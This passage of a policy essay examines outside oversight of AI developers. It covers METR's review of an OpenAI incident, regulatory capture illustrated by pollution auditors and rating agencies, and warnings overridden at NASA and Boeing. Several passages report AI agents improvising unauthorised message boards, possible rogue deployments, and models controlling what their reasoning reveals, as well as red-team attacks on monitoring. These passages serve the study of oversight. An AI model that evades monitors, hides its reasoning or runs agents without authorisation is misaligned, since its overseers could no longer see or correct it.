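Staff also told METR's investigators things that transcripts from the agreed period would not have shown. Several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators could not pursue this because the agreed scope did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They did report it in a footnote, so readers of the published account know to ask OpenAI what happened in May.

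This kind of help may become rarer, but that is conjecture. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, METR's technical contact, gives staff a reason to answer an evaluator's questions and volunteer nothing else, though nobody has shown that they now do so. On 22 October, three weeks after the dismissals, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had evidently not cut METR off. However, the exercise examined the system as it stood in July, so it provides little evidence of how freely staff have talked since the dismissals.

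Evaluators also depend on what models write down. Much of what METR learned about motive came from the agents' written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able, when asked, to control what their reasoning shows. If that continues, investigators with the same access will learn less from the reasoning and will rely more on what staff remember.

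### When companies and staff rely on the overseer

People inside a company may in turn rely on outside reviewers, and treat a favourable review as proof that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and a review would find such a fault half the time. If the review finds nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls to about 11%, so a manager who then assumes the model is safe would still be wrong about one time in nine.

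People may also misremember what a review covered. *OpenAI's Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states accurately that METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour and that their work informed OpenAI's own analysis. Someone who remembers only that METR investigated the break-in could easily assume that it had approved OpenAI's account or its new safeguards. METR approved neither, and it had not seen the report before publication.

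Staff may also take less care because they expect an evaluator to catch what they miss. In the invented example below, a company's staff find 80% of serious faults, and an evaluator working independently would find half.

| Situation | Staff find | At least one of them finds |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 80% | 80% |
| Evaluator added, staff equally careful | 80% | 90% |
| Evaluator added, staff less careful | 60% | 80% |
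| Staff less careful, and the evaluator looks only where they point | 60% | 60% |

In the third row, the drop in care cancels the evaluator's entire benefit. The result in the fourth row is worse than having no evaluator, because the evaluator can only confirm faults staff already know about. This is why it mattered that METR could check OpenAI's data with a random sample. An evaluator who chooses some of the evidence independently can find faults that nobody inside has noticed.

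There appears to be no published evidence of either form of complacency at an AI company. Darley and Latané's seizure experiment makes the second one plausible, since students were slower to help when they believed others could also hear the seizure. But those students thought the other witnesses had heard what they had. An engineer usually knows that METR hasn't read the trial logs, and may feel more responsible as a result. A survey could test this by asking staff whether they would report a particular fault, after telling half of them that an outside evaluator was reviewing the system.

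### An ally for the person who speaks up

The opposing view is that outside scrutiny makes insiders more willing to speak up. The engineer whose manager wants more evidence can point out that an evaluator will ask about the nine misses anyway. The manager then has more reason to act, because ignoring the warning risks public embarrassment. In the earlier example, an unprotected engineer spoke up only if they put the chance of success above 14%. An evaluator's interest could raise a 5% chance above that threshold without any change in the law.

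There is good evidence that outside review changes what companies do and write. When METR (2025) examined an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, it asked for further non-public evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. OpenAI likewise changed its gpt-oss tests after outside review. It is not public whether an employee in either case had already raised the same points and been overruled, so it is unclear whether the reviewers were supporting an internal warning or simply giving the work another reading.

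Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how an outside reader can use what insiders wrote down. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

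METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing suggests that METR's review may have contributed, though Anthropic could have been planning the announcement already. Because the doubts had been written into the private version, an outsider could at least find them.

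It is less clear whether evaluators lead people to write more down. Staff who expect outsiders to read a document may record their doubts carefully, or they may move the frank discussion to a phone call, as a company's lawyers might well recommend. METR's interviews at Anthropic give staff another way to pass on what is missing from the documents, but US whistleblower laws don't protect a warning to METR. An engineer who wants both an ally and legal protection should report the nine misses in writing to a manager with authority to investigate them, and let METR find the message.

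## When does industry influence weaken an outside overseer?

An evaluator can help an engineer who has an unwelcome finding only if it is willing to report what the company would rather not hear. Critics have often accused overseers in older industries of failing to do this, and scholars have studied the problem, known as regulatory capture, since at least the 1950s.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected most industries to prefer rules that keep competitors out, rather than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways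 were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A ProMarket article published fifty years after his 1971 paper praised his work but called his most famous line an overclaim.

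Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars too often diagnose capture from a good story. One favourite example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. Olney wrote that as the commission aged, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". This was a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, and it doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

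Carpenter and Moss call regulation captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed" away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. (The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* discusses the definition.) To prove capture, a researcher must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that the regulator departed from it in the industry's favour and that the industry caused this. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, warns that this is very difficult to demonstrate. Capture can also be partial, and a partly captured regulator may still protect the public better than no regulator would.

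By this standard, METR's admission that it thought about future invitations while drafting its Hugging Face report is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove capture. Nobody appears to have shown that the report's conclusions favoured OpenAI.

In another chapter, on the 2008 financial crisis, James Kwak describes how an industry can influence regulators without bribing them. Regulators may adopt the industry's view because they identify with the people in it, move in the same social circles or look up to them. This influence is hard for anyone to detect, including the official being influenced, who feels only that sensible people agree.

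Industry influence can reach an overseer by at least five routes:

- **Payment:** the company chooses the overseer and pays its fees.
- **Jobs:** the overseer's staff used to work for the company or hope to.
- **Information:** the overseer knows only what the company shows it.
- **Standards:** the company helps write the rules that the overseer applies.
- **Political spending:** the company helps decide who makes the law and what powers the overseer gets.

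Shared outlook can strengthen any of these, but especially jobs and information, because both bring the same people together.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest causal evidence on how payment affects overseers comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study normally chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

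This system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

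In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants also did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

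In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise back-checks at a sample of them too. For particulates (fine dust from boilers), the auditors had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were false passes.

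Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator punishing extreme violations far more often than small ones, so honest audits gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to change. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit,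 but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they had no randomised comparison to confirm this.

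Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year from one client, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Honesty costs the firm $300,000 on average over the next year. If a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing a false pass, and exposure would cost the firm $1 million in other business, lying costs only $200,000 on average, so the firm does better by lying. If a public body assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, honesty no longer costs the firm that $300,000, and the same back-checks are enough to make lying the worse choice.

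The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of around $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

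While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was equivalent to about one bond in five moving up a whole rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 money, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million.

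The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that a general change in the bond market caused the rise. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which points to a conflict of interest. But the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before.

The Progressive Policy Institute defends the issuer-pays system, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even around the 2008 crisis, higher-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often over ten years. This is weak evidence, because ratings can be in the right order and still all be too generous. But changing who pays doesn't fully solve the problem either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes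 preliminary evidence that people who rate companies for an investor tend to give ratings that suit that investor's position.

### What AI policy experts told researchers

No comparable experiment exists for AI. The most detailed study of the industry's influence, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), relies on interviews. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States. The researchers showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

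| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as losing a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy at that point. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern.

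Wei and colleagues didn't pick the experts at random. They also didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' view is missing. The table they showed the experts may have prompted some answers. The counts show in how many interviews a form of influence came up, but not how often it changed a law. The interviews also predate almost everything the government has done about frontier models.

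Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more critical of the companies in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of influence in news articles published around major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are better evidence of what companies attempt than of whether they succeed.

### Who pays AI evaluators and auditors

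METR has long taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It depends on donations instead, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. If METR lost a developer's goodwill, it would therefore lose access to that developer's models but keep its income.

METR has also published findings that developers would not want to advertise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its pilot assessment of four developers. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

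Donors can have preferences too, as the research on investor-paid ratings suggests. Many donors to AI safety groups already believe that AI is dangerous, so an evaluator might worry that reassuring results would disappoint them. Other donors may own shares in the companies under review. An evaluator can reduce both concerns by publishing its donors' names and committing to its methods before it sees any results.

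The auditors promised under the White House Accord are likely to have a more serious conflict of interest. The six companies agreed to hire them, which suggests each will choose and pay its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. American companies also hire their own financial auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that after the Enron scandal Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to their clients, but left this arrangement in place.

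AI auditors' conflict of interest could be worse because they have so few potential clients. A Gujarati auditor who angered one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI auditor that loses one of six clients may lose a sixth of its market. Having few auditors could help, because each would have more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues don't think this is enough without a regulator watching. As far as they knew, the audited company hired its own auditor in every such market.

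### Staff who move between companies and overseers

Several leading evaluators once worked for the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the group that became METR. That group began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The UK AI Security Institute has also recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

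An evaluator who has trained frontier models inside a company knows which logs exist and which answers are evasive. They may also have friends at the company, and be so used to its assumptions that they don't question them.

The hope of a future job could also affect an evaluator's judgement. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI companies can pay far more than a non-profit or a government, so an evaluator has a financial reason to stay on good terms with every AI company. That hope could also make an evaluator stricter, because finding a hidden fault shows a skill that companies want.

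One METR researcher who left for OpenAI in 2026 published criticisms of the company the day before he started, because he thought they might be harder to express once he worked there. His decision is not evidence for or against the quality of his earlier work.

Officials also move into industry. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision exempting it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. They also found that companies had paid for some technical posts within government. One expert expected the people who write the first AI rules to be "highly sought after" by industry.

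### Information and standards

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources and regulators know less than the industry. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Officials who recognise how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

A company can benefit from this without lying, by choosing which results to release and by discussing a rule in such technical detail that few outsiders can follow. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", where their opponents have to argue from statistics that the companies produce.

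Advice that appears independent can come from people with a stake in the outcome. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence, and found that 5 of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta. The article's argument could still be right, but an official reading it would want to know about those ties.

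Companies can shape standards as well as information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum, a non-profit supported by its member companies, develops common safety practices, helps members share information about threats, and has worked with philanthropists to set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. Some of this is hard to do without the companies, because a weakness that one developer finds in its model may also exist in its rivals' models.

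The forum would become a problem if regulators treated its members' agreed practices as an independent judgement of what is safe enough. Suppose the members' monitors miss between 6% and 18% of escapes. The members could easily agree that missing up to 20% is acceptable, since none of them would then have to change anything. Companies that set their own limits can pass even an honest audit, whereas plants in Gujarat that exceeded the state's limits needed a dishonest auditor to pass.

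An industry body can still be strict, as the American nuclear industry's own inspection organisation seems to be, but the forum doesn't inspect its members. Companies don't always want weak rules. One of Wei and colleagues' experts suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, because then only its competitors would have to spend more.

### Lobbying and elections

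According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. These figures measure access, and some of the meetings were probably useful to the officials.

Election spending has since grown much larger. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of political committees called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million pledged. It opposes state AI laws that it considers too restrictive, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours AI safeguards.

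Anthropic's donation could be an attempt to get rules that suit it or a defence of the public against its competitors, depending on whether a critic or a supporter is describing it. Applying Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence of what the resulting rules did. The money on both sides of the regulation debate comes from people with a stake in AI companies, so even a well-funded campaign for regulation may avoid measures that all the companies dislike.

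Political spending is also the form of industry influence furthest from an evaluator's daily work. A donation to a candidate can affect whether Congress creates a regulator, how much money that regulator gets and whether it can stop a release, even though the donation doesn't alter a METR report.

### If only the industry has the expertise

Companies and some officials argue that keeping the industry at a distance would leave oversight to people who don't understand the technology. This objection is serious, because an auditor who had never trained a model might demand pointless tests and miss a dangerous fault. Wei and colleagues themselves call industry participation essential to the policy process.

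But an overseer can use the industry's expertise without letting a company choose who judges it. The Gujarat reform kept the existing audit firms but changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. Technically qualified colleges that had no reason to please the plants did the back-checks.

Checks like these are harder to arrange for AI. Pollution auditors measure agreed quantities with standard equipment, while evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model would deceive people. But some faults are simple enough to check. Suppose an auditor reports that a monitor missed two escapes in fifty trials, and a second team repeats the test and finds nine. The auditor could still be honest, because if the true miss rate were 11%, two honest teams' counts would differ by at least seven about 4% of the time. But if the auditor repeatedly reported fewer misses than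 the second team, chance would soon become an implausible explanation.

An independent second team needs people and computing power, which governments and universities often lack. Wei and colleagues recommend more public funding for both, so that officials can get advice from outside the industry.

### Which safeguards address which route

| Safeguard | Route it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
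| Pooled fees | Payment | Companies can press together for a smaller pool |
| Assigned auditors | Payment | An auditor may still hope for a job at the company |
| Back-checks | Payment and jobs, where they lead to false reports | Faults that nobody can yet measure reliably |
| Cooling-off periods | Jobs | Old friendships and shared assumptions |
| Right to publish | Information | Evidence that the company never showed the auditor |
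| Outsiders on standards bodies | Standards | Outsiders need pay and technical help to keep up |
| Disclosure of lobbying and donations | Political spending | The spending itself |

Pooled fees work only if companies can't leave the pool. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator, depended on fees from the firms it supervised. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from another regulator, which lost Countrywide's fees. A regulator that expects firms to leave has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor that expects a company to replace it. The law should therefore require AI companies to pay into the pool, and someone other than the companies should decide how large it is.

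Cooling-off periods have a bigger drawback, because some of the best researchers would never become evaluators if they then had to wait two years before joining a developer. A narrower rule could bar people who lead a review of a company from working there for a year, and require anyone discussing a job there to leave the review at once. Evaluators should also sell any shares in companies they assess, as Barnes did with her OpenAI equity.

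The right to publish is easy to grant, and METR already has a limited form of it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on the report. None of the measures in the table does much about political spending, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that disclosure alone would curb the industry's influence.

The government could use the Accord's forthcoming minimum standards to change how the audits work before companies and auditors get used to each other. It could approve a list of auditors, assign them at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. AI companies are more complicated than textile plants, so each assignment would have to last several years to give the auditor time to learn how the company works.

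## How were engineers' warnings overridden at NASA and Boeing?

After the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, official investigators obtained documents, questioned the people involved and published detailed accounts of who had known what. Outsiders can't use company files to trace a disputed warning at OpenAI or xAI in the same way.

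### Challenger: a warning about cold weather

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to stop hot gas from escaping. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

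Thiokol had evidence that cold made the rings slow to seal, and in flight they had to seal in a fraction of a second. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, the company had tested how well a compressed ring followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the test was stopped after ten minutes.

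In June 1985, Thiokol also found that the primary ring in a joint at the rocket's nozzle had never sealed on a recent flight, and that gas had eaten into the backup ring. On 31 July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, that the same failure in a joint between the rocket's segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team to fix the joints.

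The memo led Thiokol to set up the team within three weeks, but Boisjoly complained in October that management wasn't supporting it. His colleague Robert Ebeling began a report that month with the word "HELP!" and wrote that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Ebeling had come to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

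In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to". The system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, called that entry an error, but because of it, officials at the final readiness review were not prompted to discuss the seals.

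### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. They arranged a teleconference with Marshall's managers that evening. Lund presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the contractor's advice but wouldn't launch against it. Mulloy challenged Thiokol's reasoning. He later acknowledged that he might have mentioned having to wait until April, and explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

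Thiokol's staff then muted the line and talked privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, using photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

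Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He didn't notice the change until days later. Nobody could have met that standard, because, as commission member and physicist Richard Feynman pointed out, five of the six seals had held, so a "proof" that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

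The engineers did have better evidence than they used. Those on the call compared only the seven flights with damaged joints between segments, which had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and saw no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern much clearer:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

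If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 0.5%. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. But the forecast was for about 26°F, far colder than any of these flights, and the rings were at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

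The warning went no higher than Marshall. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, acknowledged deciding not to take it to the next level. Late that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but they discussed rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. Mulloy said he considered the O-rings a matter for his own level, and one that had been resolved. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

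The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason disputed that NASA's comments had influenced him much, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts.

Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified against his company's account. He later said that managers excluded him from the joint's redesign and that colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He took sick leave for what doctors diagnosed as post-traumatic stress and never returned to Thiokol. He sued the company and lost, then spent years lecturing on engineering ethics. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued from Florida against the launch, alerted the commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. Thiokol demoted him but reversed the demotion after members of Congress objected, and he later led the redesign.

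### Following the rules to a bad decision

After years of work on NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch resulted from the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from a safety standard as normal. She rejected the explanation that managers under pressure knowingly broke safety rules. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) attributes the normalisation of deviance to production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture.

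For the O-rings, each step had a technical justification. The original design allowed for no erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. NASA therefore accepted erosion as a known risk, with a margin of about 5%. Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Then the nozzle ring that never sealed lost 0.171 inches. Mulloy responded with a "launch constraint", which required a review of the problem before every flight, but he then waived it for six flights in a row, all of which returned safely.

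O-ring erosion occurred on seven of the nine flights in the year before the Challenger accident. Vaughan told the Columbia investigators in 2003 that "it became a routine signal, not a warning sign" (quoted by Spaceflight Now).

The teleconference also followed NASA's customs. Engineers were supposed to support their claims with numbers, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify his concern. The contractor was supposed to approve the launch in writing, and it did. Vaughan argued that this conformity made the decision possible. If she was right, punishing people who break rules would not have prevented the launch, because the rules themselves had come to allow the danger.

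Vaughan's other main idea, "structural secrecy", is that information gets lost between layers of an organisation even when nobody is hiding anything. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes it as a lack of communication within NASA's layers of administration. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made a leak past the primary ring more likely. Two weeks later, NASA's top-level review received only a single reference to acceptable erosion, with no mention of temperature.

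Her account doesn't fit everything the commission found. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but senior officials apparently never learned of this one. Aldrich also thought that some reviews had bypassed the documented reporting channels. So rule-following better explains why Marshall accepted the erosion than why people above Marshall knew so little about it.

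An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose it releases a model whose monitor misses 6% of escapes, above the company's limit of 5%, and nothing bad happens. It could then raise the limit to 8% for the next model and cite the first release as evidence that this is safe. Every release could have a signed approval, so employees would have no broken rule to report.

### Columbia: three requests for photographs

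On 16 January 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of foam insulation up to 27 inches long came off Columbia's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds into launch and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2013). The foam made a hole in the wing's heat shield. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

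NASA's early design engineers worried a great deal about falling foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* explains that parts of the heat shield are so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them leaves a mark. But foam had come off on about 65 of the 79 missions, up to Columbia's last, for which NASA had usable pictures. Every shuttle it had hit before then had landed safely, and managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem.

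Staff who reviewed the launch film the next day saw the strike but couldn't see whether it had damaged the wing. Over the following days, engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken. The board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, Spaceflight Now reported.

Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer at the Johnson Space Center, made one of the requests on behalf of the team studying the strike. He sent it through his engineering managers instead of the people running the mission. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, heard that somebody wanted pictures. According to The New York Times (2003), she told reporters that she spent much of 22 January asking who it was but learned nothing. NASA then withdrew an inquiry it had already made to the Defense Department.

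Ham said she never received a formal request and nobody raised the subject at her team's meetings (Spaceflight Now). Her account could be true and management could still have failed seriously, because she was looking for a formal requirement while the engineers thought they had asked and managers had refused. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it. He later said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting Ham led.

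Managers also wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was serious. Meanwhile, a hurried analysis led by Boeing, a NASA contractor, concluded that the strike did not endanger the flight, based on tests with much smaller pieces of debris. The board noted that the engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

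Pictures might not have saved the crew. Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, told senators it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have shown the damage (CBS News). At the board's request, NASA later studied what it could have done if it had known about the hole early and for certain. It judged that a rescue by a second shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but feasible.

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joints and set up a safety office at its headquarters that was meant to be independent of the shuttle programme. The joints never failed again, but the organisational changes did not last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 NASA was once more too relaxed about departures from expected performance and under pressure to keep to a schedule. It also found that safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their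 money and did not speak up, so they could not provide checks and balances.

The board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam. But before shuttles flew again in 2005, several members of a group reviewing NASA's preparations wrote that the agency had concentrated on the 15 steps the board required before the next flight and neglected the older faults in how it worked (SpaceRef).

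### How Boeing's employees came to act for the regulator

At NASA, one agency both ran the shuttle and judged whether it was safe. A separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must approve American airliners. But the FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part itself, so it uses delegated certification, in which a company's own employees carry out some of the official checks. For a new design, this works roughly as follows:

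1. The FAA authorises the company to run a certification unit and approves the unit's procedures.
2. The company's engineers design a system and propose how they will show that it meets the safety rules.
3. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to leave to the unit.
4. The engineers test the system and write up the results.
5. For delegated checks, a member of the unit decides on the FAA's behalf whether the results comply with the rules.
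6. The FAA approves the whole design.

Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own certificate, and the FAA can delegate that inspection as well.

Boeing employs and pays the members of its unit. Before 2009, the FAA appointed people in this role individually and supervised them directly. Under the system Boeing joined that year, the company chose them and managed their work, and the FAA mainly supervised the unit as a whole. The unit had well over a thousand members, while the FAA office responsible for Boeing had a few dozen staff.

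Delegation has advantages. A Boeing specialist in flight controls may understand a new system better than anyone at the FAA, and can spot a fault early enough to change the design cheaply. But a specialist who refuses to approve a colleague's work can delay an aircraft that their employer has already taken orders for.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

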